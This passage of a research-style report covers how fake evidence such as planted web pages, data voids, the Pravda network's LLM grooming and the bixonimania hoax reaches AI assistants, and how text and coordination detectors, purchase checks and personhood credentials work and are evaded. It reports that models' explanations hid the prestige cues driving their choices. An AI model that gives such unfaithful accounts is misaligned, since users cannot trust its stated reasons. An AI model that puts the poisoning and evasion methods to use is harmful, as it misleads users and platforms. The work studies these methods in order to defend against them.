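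In a pilot study with three small models, the journal or conference had the most influence on which papers the models chose, followed by the authors' h-indexes and the citation count. Institutions hardly mattered. Jinadu and colleagues call any such influence a bias because the question asked only for relevant papers. Still, a person who could see only an abstract might sensibly prefer a paper from a selective conference. The harm depends on how easily someone could fake these details and on whether the user knows that the details influenced the choice.

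Telling the models to ignore prestige changed their explanations more than their choices. With the strongest instruction, the share of explanations that mentioned prestige fell from 31.6% to 7.6%, but the share of recommendations that changed after a swap fell only from 44.2% to 31.4%. A user who reads an assistant's reasons may therefore find no mention of the cue that determined the recommendation. A milder instruction slightly increased the influence of prestige on the three leading commercial models as a group.

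In *What Gets Cited*, Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026) gave six models pairs of product reviews that differed in one respect and recorded which review each answer cited first. They replaced brand names with invented ones so that the models could not rely on familiar brands. Across 252,000 trials, four features made a review more likely to be cited first in every model: relevance to the question, a stated price, a recent rather than an old date, and being first in the list. Better ratings and more reviews also tended to help, but neither effect was statistically significant in more than three of the six models.

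The importance of dates is worrying enough to outweigh the reassurance from the weak result for reviews, because anyone can put this year's date on an old page without accounts, purchases or new text. The effect of a fake's position is less clear. SearchGEO found that moving fakes within a longer list had no significant effect, but it measured whether a model recommended a product, while *What Gets Cited* measured which of two sources came first in the answer.

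Moore and Dunne (2026) instead studied live systems in *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* They collected about two million citations from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, using questions relevant to 19 business software companies. Pages that shared more words with the questions received more citations. The website a page belonged to mattered far more than features that marketers often recommend, such as a list of frequently asked questions.

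Moore and Dunne measured a site's authority by how often AI answers cited its pages. Their result shows that some sites receive far more citations than others, but not whether those sites earned them by being reliable. It therefore may not show that an established website is a cue that fakers cannot easily copy. Both studies come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Sprinklr, which employs Vishwakarma and colleagues, tried out the resulting checklist internally, and Moore and Dunne's company measures how visible brands are in AI answers.

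### Topics with few reliable pages

Faking evidence is easier when there is little genuine evidence to compete with. A data void is a topic or search phrase with little or no reliable content on the web. Guerra and colleagues created 56 of them by inventing harmless claims, such as that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. They published one AI-written page about each claim, waited 25 days, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about it. Unlike Chen and colleagues, they used the live web, so their pages had to get into the search results without help.

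The planted page appeared in 31% of the 504 answers, usually as a cited source. Visibility made the biggest difference. Pages on new sites that nobody had submitted to a search engine never appeared. Pages on a site more than six years old appeared in 38% of answers from ChatGPT, 52% from Sonar Pro and 78% from Gemini. False claims attached to recent events succeeded most often, and conspiracy theories least often.

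An assistant can mention a page without endorsing it. The most useful answer would have been that only one obscure page made the claim. But of the 149 answers that cited or used the planted material, 109 (73.2%) contained no warning about it. That is about 22% of all the questions.

Users could do little to protect themselves. Asking in a skeptical tone made a warning more likely, but it did not reliably keep the planted page out of the answer. Even when asked skeptically, Gemini warned about the material only 29% of the time and ChatGPT 54%. The questions all contained the invented terms or claims, so the results apply to people who have already heard a rumor and want to check it. Someone who asked a general question about the airshow would probably never have seen the red aircraft mentioned.

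Data voids may also explain the apparent success of the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. The French agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about a multilingual model, recounts that the network had more than 190 sites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Investigators concluded that it mainly aimed to get its claims into the training data of LLMs, a tactic known as LLM grooming. In a 2025 audit by Sadeghi and Blachez, ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers.

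That figure does not show that the volume of articles changed what the models learned. Guerra and colleagues cite research by Alyukov and others that attributes the appearance of Kremlin-linked sites in chatbots' answers to data voids, not flooding. If auditors ask about a rumor that few reliable outlets have covered, a chatbot that searches the web may find little except the network's own pages. If this explanation is right, 3.6 million articles help the network mainly by covering many neglected topics, and a chatbot would repeat the propaganda much less often when asked about widely reported news.

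Which remedy would work also depends on the explanation. The developers of TildeOpen excluded the network's sites from their training data, which stops the model from learning the claims there. This doesn't help if an assistant built on the model finds the same sites through a search engine. Blocking the sites from search would help in that case, as would reliable pages about the rumors.

### The disease that did not exist

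A Swedish medical researcher, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, tested whether false claims could reach chatbots through scientific papers. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, in early 2024 her team published two blog posts and two preprints about "bixonimania", an invented eye condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens. The lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser". The papers thanked colleagues aboard the Starship Enterprise, and at least one said it was entirely made up.

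By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini was explaining its cause. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit the disease. Some of these responses answered questions about discolored eyelids that did not name the disease. In this respect the test went further than the study of data voids, because a patient could have received the false diagnosis without having heard of bixonimania.

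The test has no control group, and the published accounts quote individual answers without reporting how often chatbots gave them. The test therefore shows that the mistake could happen but not how common it was. Other evidence suggests that the scientific format mattered. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* summarizes a 2026 study by Omar and colleagues, who ran 3.4 million prompts through 20 LLMs and found that the models' safeguards could not reliably separate true claims from false ones written in familiar clinical language.

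Some scientists also made this mistake, citing the fake preprints in their own work, apparently without reading them. A journal later retracted one of these papers. Before the retraction, a search agent could have found a published article that seemed to confirm the preprints. The hoax then had a citation chain like the ones in SearchGEO, except that a real journal had published part of it.

### Corrections that do not reach the copies

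Chatbots have become more cautious about bixonimania. The American Council on Science and Health's *Should you trust an AI doctor?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT called the term probably made up in March 2026, but a few days later described the disease as a proposed new subtype of a real skin condition. It also reports that Copilot said doctors did not widely recognize the diagnosis but still cited articles as evidence for it. These inconsistent answers suggest that the chatbots were still drawing on the false claim as well as the correction. By then the hoax was well known and had its own Wikipedia page, so even a correct answer would not show that a chatbot could recognize a new fake.

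Retractions have a similar problem. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models that could not search the web the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted papers. Depending on the model, they said that 82% to 88% of these papers had not been retracted. They raised only 28 false alarms in a comparison set of 34,070 sound papers. When one of these models says a paper has not been retracted, the likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.2 at most, which is next to no evidence. Models that search the web could do better, but only if they look up whether the paper has been retracted.

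A correction may work better if it names the reports that repeated the original error. In another part of the study, Boots let a false claim spread through groups of twelve agents and then sent every agent a correction. When the correction named only the original source, 14.4% of the agents' decisions remained wrong, compared with 8.1% when it also listed the later reports that depended on that source. The agents also corrected 36 of 63 faulty reports when they received the list, compared with 16 when they didn't.

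Every agent received a notice in both versions, so the improvement did not come from reaching more agents. But the notices that listed other reports were also longer and more specific, which may itself have helped. Erasing the agents' earlier conversations gave no clear benefit.

Boots could list the dependent reports because the system had recorded which reports cited which. The web has no complete record of this kind. Any such list would miss a page that rewords a false claim without linking to its source, and an LLM can produce such pages in very large numbers.

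## Detecting machine-written text and coordinated accounts

A platform can try to remove fakes before readers or AI assistants see them by checking whether a machine wrote the text or whether the accounts behave too similarly to be independent. Text detectors have improved a great deal since 2024, but many honest people now write with AI too, so machine-written text isn't necessarily deceptive. Coordination detectors look for accounts that falsely appear independent, though they can mistake a genuine campaign for a fake one.

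### What a text detector measures

An LLM writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, so its text tends to be more predictable than a person's. Many detectors measure this with perplexity. A second language model reads the passage and estimates how probable each word was, given the words before it. For *n* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(log *p*₁ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*)

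If a language model gave every word in a text a one-in-ten chance, the text's perplexity is 10. Less predictable words raise the score, and a low score suggests that a machine wrote the text. *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) describes several refinements, such as Binoculars, which compares the predictions of two open models. Other detectors, including the commercial product Pangram, are classifiers trained on labeled examples of human and AI writing. None of these methods requires a watermark from the LLM's developer.

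Short posts are hard to classify by perplexity because it is an average, and a short post has few words to average over. If words varied independently, the random error in the average would shrink with the square root of the length, so a 30-word review would have five times the error of a 750-word essay. Many short reviews are also predictable whether a person or a machine writes them, because there are few ways to say that a kettle works well.

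Edited text is also difficult to detect because many of the words are still a person's. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports that Binoculars caught 0.9% of one set of AI-edited passages, while the best trained classifier caught 59%. That classifier caught only 13% of another set, in which the passages had minor polishing. Dash and colleagues found that the perplexity scores of their AI-paraphrased campaign posts almost completely overlapped with those of the human originals. Five older detectors averaged between 51% and 64% accuracy at telling the two apart, where guessing would score 50%.

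### Error rates in independent tests

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) is one of the few independent tests of AI-text detectors to include product reviews. It used reviews from before 2020 and AI versions by four LLMs. Epoch AI, a research group, tested June 2026 versions of the same three commercial detectors used in that paper on passages of about 500 words. Some of its AI passages came from a simple request, and others imitated a particular author after the LLM had read five samples of that author's writing.

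| Text | Error | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews, about 80 words on average | Human text flagged | 0.5% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| | AI text missed | 0–0.5% | 0.5–5.0% | 0–1.6% |
| Amazon reviews under 50 words | Human text flagged | 1.9% | 3.0% | – |
| | AI text missed | 0–1.5% | 1.5–13.4% | – |
| 500-word passages | Human text flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| | Plain AI text missed | 0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
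| | Imitations missed | 10% | 11% | 18% |

The review figures are a best case. A detector scores each text and labels it AI-written if the score is above a chosen cutoff, and Jabarian and Imas chose the cutoffs that worked best on the texts they were testing. For Pangram, the best cutoff was 1.0 for novels but 0.0077 for Amazon reviews, on a scale from 0 to 1. A platform can't know the best cutoff in advance. AI-written restaurant reviews scored only 0.80 to 0.89 higher on average than human ones. If most scores were close to 0 or 1, an ordinary cutoff of 0.5 would have missed roughly 10–20% of the AI-written reviews.

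Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives a much lower false-positive rate for English product reviews, 0.004%, or one in 25,000. Jabarian and Imas's sample is too small to test that figure. With a cutoff of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of their 1,992 human passages, which rules out only rates above about 0.15%.

Error rates can be higher on ordinary web pages than on tidy test passages. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran two free detectors on 1.3 million English pages from before 2022, when almost any flag had to be a mistake. An open version of Pangram flagged 4.5% of pages and Binoculars flagged 3.0%. On the shortest pages, Pangram flagged 3.7% and Binoculars 6.9%. The detectors rarely made the same mistake, and in a slightly larger set both flagged only 0.3% of pages. Requiring both to flag a page would therefore spare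 many genuine writers but miss more AI text. On one benchmark, each detector caught about 72% of AI passages, but both caught only 58%.

General-purpose LLMs have also become good detectors. In early 2025, the seven that Meng and colleagues tested on reviews did no better than chance. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written documents and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Pangram 4.1 did equally well, though one of the researchers works for Pangram. The documents averaged 751 words, so the results may not hold for a two-sentence review.

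A determined faker can make detection much harder. Dawkins and colleagues further trained (fine-tuned) four LLMs on up to 2,000 real tweets, at a cost of between 3 cents and $26 per model. A classifier trained on matching examples identified up to 99% of tweets from the original models but was significantly less accurate on tweets from the fine-tuned ones. Detectors without such training did particularly badly. People were right 54% of the time. The researchers did not test Pangram or the newest LLMs, which might do better.

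Fakers can also buy "humanizers", tools that rewrite AI text to avoid detection. Jabarian and Imas found that one of them, StealthGPT, made GPTZero miss about half or more of the AI text in most categories but had little effect on Pangram. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), however, fewer than 4% of AI-rewritten research abstracts remained detectable by Pangram or GPTZero after humanizing. A detector that resists one humanizer may therefore fail against another.

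### Why many flags are wrong

A platform can trust a detector's flags less when fakes are rare. Suppose that 10% of reviews are fake, and that a detector catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 5% of genuine reviews. Among 10,000 reviews, it flags 900 of the 1,000 fakes and 450 of the 9,000 genuine ones, so a third of the flagged reviews are genuine. If only 1% of reviews are fake, the same detector flags 90 fakes and 495 genuine reviews, so about 85% of the flagged reviews are genuine.

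| Fakes caught | Genuine reviews flagged | Share of flags that are wrong, if 10% are fake | Share of flags that are wrong, if 1% are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 33% | 85% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 4% | 33% |

A flag from the weaker detector has a likelihood ratio of 18, which is strong evidence that a review is fake. But if only one review in 100 is fake, a flagged review is still probably genuine.

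Small error rates also affect many people on a large site. If 90% of Trustpilot's 70 million reviews in 2025 were genuine, a detector that wrongly flagged 0.5% of those would flag about 315,000 genuine reviews. Asking these reviewers for a receipt would inconvenience them, but deleting their reviews would silence them and remove evidence that other shoppers could have used.

Detectors wrongly flag some groups' writing more often than others'. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) recounts an earlier study in which one detector flagged nearly 98% of English-test essays by Chinese students. The earlier study attributed this to perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, because people writing in a second language often use simpler and more predictable words. Better detectors may have reduced this bias, but a platform should measure it on its own users before acting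 on flags.

Even an unproven accusation can be public and embarrassing. In May 2026, a writer was accused of using AI for a story entered in the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Granta, which published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it. Desai and colleagues report that the writer was cleared and went on to win the prize.

### AI authorship is a poor sign of fraud

A text detector looks only for AI writing, whereas the calculation above assumes that it looks for fake reviews. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 reviews are fraudulent, that AI wrote 80 of those, and that a fifth of the 900 honest customers used AI to write theirs. A perfect text detector would flag 80 fraudulent reviews and 180 honest ones, so 69% of the flagged reviews would be honest. It would also miss the 20 fraudulent reviews that people wrote themselves.

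The figure of one honest customer in five is invented, but AI writing is now common. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, though they did not study reviews or social media posts. Detectors can flag honest writers who use AI to edit their work. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that Pangram flagged 64–80% of human-written abstracts that AI had refined, and GPTZero flagged 38–49%.

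A newer approach is to ask separately who wrote the words and who had the ideas. In a small test by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 classified the ideas as human in 99% of the texts where AI had supplied only the wording. This could help a customer who asks ChatGPT to tidy up notes about a faulty stroller. But a seller who tells an LLM to praise the stroller's brakes has also supplied a human idea, so only evidence about the purchase or the account can show whether the reviewer used the product.

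### How coordination detectors work

Coordination detectors rely on the assumption that genuine users act differently from one another, so they can work without identifying who or what wrote a post. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) describes the usual method, which starts with a graph that links each account to its actions, such as the web addresses it shared or the minutes in which it posted. Software then turns this into a second graph that links accounts with similar actions.

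A simple measure of similarity, the Jaccard index, divides the number of actions two accounts have in common by the number of different actions they took altogether. If two accounts each posted ten web addresses and eight were the same, they posted twelve different addresses, so the index is 8/12, or 0.67. Two unrelated accounts with one address in common would score 1/19, about 0.05. Many systems also give rare actions more weight, because two accounts that link to the same obscure blog are more likely to be connected than two that link to the BBC. Others compare the meaning of posts by converting each one into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists.

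The software then discards weak links between accounts and looks for dense clusters. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) compared 49,333 accounts by the posts they repeated and the hashtags, links, words and images they used. The researchers kept only the top 0.001% of similarity scores, which left 542 accounts in 11 clusters, and examined each cluster by hand.

Researchers rely partly on judgment to separate strong links between accounts from weak ones. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026) makes the cutoff less arbitrary by randomly shuffling which accounts are connected to which actions. If two accounts are far more similar than expected from the shuffled data, chance is an unlikely explanation. But two people may share the same web links because they belong to the same political party, so the similarity does not prove that one operator controls both accounts.

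### A test with planted campaigns

Outside researchers rarely know which accounts on a real platform belong to a campaign, so they cannot easily count a detector's mistakes. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, solved this by adding invented campaigns to a saved copy of real Telegram data, without posting anything to Telegram itself. The real data contained more than a million messages from 195 public channels that covered the conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Israel and Iran. Each invented campaign had 5, 10 or 20 channels. For each channel, an LLM wrote ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus one or four posts that pushed a fictional story.

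The table gives each detector's AUC, which is the chance that the detector ranks a random campaign channel as more suspicious than a random genuine one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

| What the detector compares | Campaign it suits | AUC | What the operator changes | AUC afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Every channel copies one text | 1.00 | Rewords each post | 0.36–0.53 |
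| Shared links | Every post has the same link | 1.00 | Drops the link | About 0.5 |
| Timing | All post within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Spreads posts over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar wording | Reworded posts with distinctive names | 0.86–0.93 | Leaves out the names | 0.74–0.80 |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | Posts once a day, without distinctive names | 0.87–0.94 |

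An operator can defeat the three simplest detectors with almost no effort by rewording posts, posting them at different times and leaving out links. Comparing the meanings of posts worked much better, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

Even with scores of 0.87 and 0.94 for quiet campaigns, the detector raised many false alarms, because genuine channels far outnumbered campaign channels and some resembled each other even more closely than the campaign channels did. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one campaign channel. To catch 80% of the hardest campaign, the detector had to flag 16.6% of genuine channels. With ten campaign channels and about 195 genuine ones, that means eight correct flags and 32 wrong ones.

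The rate of wrong flags also varied between groups. It was 30% for "alternative geopolitics" channels and 27% for those aligned with Iran, but 2% for Palestinian and Arab channels, and none of the eight Israeli channels were flagged. In a different test, the detector that compared wording flagged five of the eight Israeli channels. Channels that relay the same news agencies were the most likely to look like a coordinated campaign.

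Antonakaki and Ioannidis then repeated the test in a simulation where an LLM also wrote the ordinary channels' posts, and every detector failed. The simulated channels were about 40 times more alike in meaning than the real ones, so the campaign no longer stood out. The result suggests that coordination will become harder to detect as AI writing spreads, although real people who use AI to write will probably remain more varied than 100 copies of one model. Some of the simulated ordinary channels also picked up and repeated the campaign's story, and the detectors flagged several of them as part of the campaign.

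### Genuine campaigns that look fake

Suppose a patients' group emails its 5,000 members a link, three talking points and a suggested hashtag, and asks them to oppose a hospital closure. Within a day, hundreds of accounts have shared the link with similar comments, including some new accounts whose owners joined the site to take part. A coordination detector would correctly identify a dense cluster of coordinated accounts, even though they deceived nobody about how many people objected.

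People can also act alike without an organizer. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that viral trends and memes produce similar patterns. *Detecting Coordinated Behaviour on Video-First Platforms* (2025), a study of TikTok, says that its method probably picks up a significant amount of this activity.

AI makes genuine campaigns harder to tell apart from ones run with fake accounts. Schroeder and colleagues point out that a personal AI tool could help someone with little time or limited language skills take part in a campaign, which would make genuine posts more alike. Operators of fake accounts could also train their personas to copy the statistical patterns of real grassroots movements.

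### What platforms can see and researchers cannot

The platform could tell the patients' group from a fake crowd much more easily, because it can usually see which devices and internet addresses the accounts use, when they log in, and whether they share a phone number or payment card. The group's hundreds of members would use different phones in different homes, and a single operator would have to imitate that variety. A shop can also check whether a reviewer bought the product.

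Outside researchers mostly see public posts, and even those have become harder to collect. Dash and colleagues studied about 690,000 tweets from 2020 and say that changes to X's data access have since made such a collection unreasonably expensive. Telegram publishes no data on the accounts it removes. Some platforms release lists of accounts they have banned, but these omit every campaign the platform missed, so a detector that matches them perfectly may miss the same campaigns. The lists also don't show which accounts worked together.

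This makes it hard to check a platform's claims about its own performance. Platforms also have some reason to tolerate fake accounts, which add to the activity figures that bring in revenue. Schroeder and colleagues therefore propose outside audits of detection systems and bot traffic, and access for independent researchers that protects users' privacy. The European Union's Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers request non-public data from the largest platforms. Researchers can also create fake activity themselves and measure how much of it stays up, as Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues did when they bought engagement for their own posts. This method measures how well a platform catches fakes, but not how many genuine users it punishes.

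### What detection costs a manipulator

Schroeder and colleagues argue that detection should aim to make manipulation more expensive and riskier, since no detector will catch everything. By that standard, text detectors do little against a capable operator. Fine-tuning a model cost Dawkins and colleagues at most $26, or less than a thirtieth of a cent per post over 100,000 posts. Detectors are more useful against careless operators, because plain AI text of reasonable length rarely gets past them.

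Evading coordination detectors takes more work as a campaign grows. In the Telegram test, the operator escaped the best detector partly by cutting campaign posts from four a day to one. An operator who wanted to keep the same volume would need four times as many channels, each with its own cover posts.

Removing accounts also makes each surviving account more expensive. If an account costs *c* and the platform removes a share *d* of accounts before they have any effect, the operator pays *c*/(1 − *d*) per surviving account. Catching nine accounts in ten multiplies the price by ten. At the prices Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found, a surviving account on X would cost about €0.13 instead of €0.013, which would deter almost nobody. On VKontakte, it would cost about €7 instead of €0.72. Catching 99 in 100 would multiply the original prices by a hundred, but if the platform did this by lowering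 its threshold for removal, it would also remove many more genuine users.

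## Making each voice cost something to fake

Besides removing accounts, platforms can make crowds harder to fake by requiring each participant to provide something that one operator would struggle to supply a thousand times, such as a purchase, a deposit or proof of being a distinct person. Governments can add the risk of punishment. One simple formula can account for all of these deterrents.

### What a fake campaign costs

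For a campaign of *N* reviews,

cost = *N* × (text + account + eligibility) + expected penalty

The cost of faking a review includes writing the text, getting an account to post it from, and meeting any other requirement the site sets, such as a purchase. It also includes the expected penalty, which is the probability of punishment multiplied by its size.

Suppose a seller wants 1,000 reviews. A person charges $5 to write each one, an LLM does it for a cent, and an account costs 10 cents. Leaving penalties aside, the totals are:

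| | Person writes the text | LLM writes the text | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No purchase required | $5,100 | $110 | 98% |
| $20 purchase required | $25,100 | $20,110 | 20% |

AI saves the seller $4,990 in both rows, but only the open site becomes cheap to attack. Requiring a purchase used to make this campaign about five times as expensive. It makes it about 180 times as expensive when an LLM writes the text, so the purchase check now matters much more.

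Some attacks on open sites don't need text. Mothership's *S'pore beauty chain hit by chain of dubious 1-star Google reviews* (2026) describes a Singapore business that received a series of one-star ratings on Google Maps after a stranger offered to help it remove negative reviews. Most of the ratings had no comment, and the business could not match the reviewers to its customer records. If the reviewers had never been customers, a purchase check would have blocked all their ratings.

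The $20 figure is too high for sellers who promote their own products, because most of the money comes back to them. If the product costs $6 to make and ship, and the marketplace keeps $3 of each sale, a fake review costs the seller about $9 and the whole campaign about $9,100. Someone attacking a rival's product pays the full $20.

### Reviews from buyers only

The best-known study of what a purchase check achieves is *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014), which compared reviews of 2,931 US hotels on TripAdvisor and Expedia in October 2011. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked at least one night at that hotel through Expedia in the previous six months.

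The average hotel had 3.52 stars on TripAdvisor and 3.95 on Expedia, but the two sites may attract different travelers, so this gap does not show that TripAdvisor had more fakes. The researchers therefore checked whether the gap was wider for hotels whose owners or neighbors had more reason to cheat. A hotel with a competitor next door is a natural target for fake negative reviews, especially if the competitor is independent and its owner has no other hotels.

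The reviews fitted the expected pattern. Relative to Expedia, the share of one- and two-star reviews on TripAdvisor was 4.7 percentage points higher for hotels within half a kilometer of such a competitor than for isolated hotels. For a hotel with 120 reviews, that is about six extra negative ones. Independent hotels with small owners also had about seven more five-star reviews than chain hotels with large owners.

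The evidence is stronger for fake criticism than for fake praise. TripAdvisor's users may simply like independent hotels more than Expedia's users do, and the estimates for praise fell by about half when the researchers accounted for other hotel characteristics. It is harder to see why TripAdvisor's users would dislike a hotel because of who owns the one next door. The method measures how much more faking there was for some hotels than for others, not the total number of fakes. The data also date from when people wrote the fakes, so the gap between the two sites may be wider now.

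Expedia's rule also kept out honest reviewers. The average hotel had 120 reviews on TripAdvisor and 42 on Expedia, partly because guests who booked elsewhere could not post on Expedia. A shop that accepts reviews only from its own buyers likewise excludes people who received the product as a gift. With a third as many honest reviews, it takes a third as many fakes to move the average by the same amount. A purchase check that makes each fake 180 times as expensive easily makes up for this, but one that only doubled the price would leave the average cheaper to manipulate than before.

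Some sites accept everyone's reviews but label those from confirmed buyers. Mayzlin and colleagues call this an interesting compromise, but note that it may discourage other reviewers and still leaves the site to decide how much their ratings should count.

Sellers can also get around a purchase check. In the refund schemes on Facebook, the recruits did buy the product. Another method, often called review hijacking, needs no new reviews. The seller attaches a new product to the page of an older one, so that reviews from people who bought the older product appear beneath the new one. In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the supplement maker Bountiful of doing this on Amazon, and the company agreed to pay $600,000. A site can prevent hijacking by checking that the product on a page is still the one that people reviewed.

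### Deposits, phone numbers and identity checks

A refundable deposit burdens honest people less than a fee does. Suppose a site takes a $10 deposit with each review and keeps it if the site judges the review fake. If the site catches 60% of fakes and wrongly accuses 1% of honest reviewers, a fake review costs $6 on average and an honest one costs 10 cents. This kind of cost difference keeps a signal informative in Spence's theory.

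The site would have to hold each deposit for a while. If it returned deposits after a day, an operator who avoided detection could post a thousand reviews one after another with the same $10. If it held them for a year, the operator would need $10,000 to post all the reviews within that year. But honest reviewers would also have to wait to get their money back, and people who write reviews for free may decide not to bother. Deposits therefore seem more practical for sellers, who already have money at stake on the site, than for reviewers.

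Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) object in *Personhood credentials* that payments in general exclude people with less money and don't stop the most profitable kinds of fraud. Checking that a user has a valid credit card is no better, because virtual card numbers are easy to get.

Phone checks add only a few cents per account in many countries. Identity documents are harder to obtain in bulk, but a remote check may rely on only a photograph or a video call. Adler and colleagues point out that AI can produce a convincing selfie of someone holding a driver's license, and that criminals can buy photographs of real people with their passports. Document checks also collect more information than a site needs. A forum doesn't need names or addresses to check whether two accounts belong to different people, and if it stores them, a thief can steal them.

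### Why separate identities need an authority

Deposits, phone checks and puzzles are all meant to distinguish one person with many accounts from many people with one account each. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), which gave the use of many fake identities its name, proved that a network cannot do this reliably by itself. The paper considers a network whose members know each other only through messages. To learn whether two names belong to different participants, a member can rely on a trusted authority, its own tests, or other members who vouch for them. Without the authority, the other two methods fail.

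A test must require something that one participant cannot do for two accounts at once. Suppose opening an account requires solving a puzzle that takes a cheap phone one minute. An operator whose computers are a thousand times as fast can open a thousand accounts in that minute. The site must also test everyone at the same time. If it tests newcomers whenever they arrive, even one cheap phone can open 1,440 accounts in a day. The short-lived deposit has the same weakness, since the operator can reuse the money.

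Vouching makes the problem worse. If a newcomer needs three existing members to vouch for it, an operator with three accounts can admit as many others as it likes. Even an operator who can pass only one test at a time can exploit members who test newcomers at different times. If there are 300 honest members and three must vouch for each newcomer, the operator can show a different name to each group of three and get 100 identities accepted.

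Without an authority, Sybil attacks are impossible only if all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests everyone else at the same time, and each identity needs more participants to vouch for it than there are dishonest participants. Douceur argues that no large system can meet these conditions. Requiring resources for each identity still limits how many an operator can create, but an operator with enough resources can always create more.

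Many systems implicitly rely on an authority. Phone verification depends on phone companies to limit how many numbers each person gets, so it became weaker when businesses began renting out virtual numbers in bulk. Douceur warned about this kind of dependence, using internet addresses as an example.

The proof does not cover how an authority should recognize a person it has already registered. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that this usually takes a manual or in-person check, which is expensive at scale. It adds that the authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

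### How proof of personhood works

Proof of personhood is meant to supply the missing authority without letting that authority watch what people do online. Adler and colleagues set out requirements for a "personhood credential," a digital certificate showing that its holder is a real person who has not already received one from the same issuer.

It works in three steps. First, a person enrolls with an issuer, such as a government or a company. The issuer checks that the applicant is human and not already enrolled, perhaps by looking at a passport or scanning part of the body. This check has to depend at least partly on the physical world, where AI cannot pass as a person.

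Second, the issuer grants one credential, which the person's phone stores as a secret number. The credential expires after a while, or the holder has to periodically reconfirm it, so a thief or buyer can't use it forever.

Third, the person uses the credential on a website. In one common design, the phone combines the secret number with the site's name to make a pseudonym:

pseudonym = H(secret, site name)

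H is a hash function, which always turns the same input into the same string of characters but is practically impossible to reverse. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows the pseudonym comes from a valid credential without revealing which one. If the person tries to open a second account on the same site, the phone generates the same pseudonym, and the site can refuse. A different site receives a different pseudonym, so the two sites cannot tell that they share a user, even if they compare records with each other and with the issuer.

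A ban also becomes harder to escape, because the site can block the pseudonym without learning the person's name. For more flexibility, a site can allow several accounts per credential. Adler and colleagues also favor having several issuers, so that no single one can shut a person out of the internet. If a site allows three accounts per credential and accepts credentials from four issuers, one person can have at most 12 accounts, and an operator who wants 1,000 needs the credentials of 84 people.

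The 2024 proposal assumes that AI cannot pass as a person offline or break advanced cryptography. The second assumption fails if someone finds a weakness in the algorithms an issuer uses, so issuers need a way to replace those algorithms.

### World ID and government wallets in 2026

The largest private attempt at such a system is World ID, from a company called Tools for Humanity. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded the company. Two of the 2024 proposal's lead authors worked at OpenAI, although the paper says it does not endorse World ID. People enroll at an Orb, a sphere that photographs their face and irises (Torpey, 2026, *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*). The resulting credential is based on the unique properties of the person's iris (Fortune, 2025).

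World had announced 6 million sign-ups by July 2024. Two years later, it reported that Orbs had verified more than 18 million people, according to a press release by Eightco (2026), an investor in the project. That means only about one person in 450 worldwide has an Orb-verified World ID. Another 21 million or so had joined World's network without Orb verification. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) puts the number of users in North America at roughly 1.1 million. A large review site that accepted reviews only from Orb-verified people would lose nearly all its reviewers.

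World has been looking for other uses. Tinder is extending a trial from Japan to the United States, and a ticketing tool helps artists reserve seats for verified humans. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes tools for banks. In October 2026, World released a version for Zoom to businesses that want to check whether the person on a call is real. Torpey notes that two of the first firms to try it, or their cryptocurrency arms, had also bought World's digital currency. So their interest is weak evidence of wider demand.

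World is also adding easier checks, which may be weaker evidence that a user is unique. Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics* reports that the latest version offers selfie authentication. But EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* reports that people must still visit an Orb for the full "Proof of Human". A site that accepts World ID therefore needs to know which check a user has passed.

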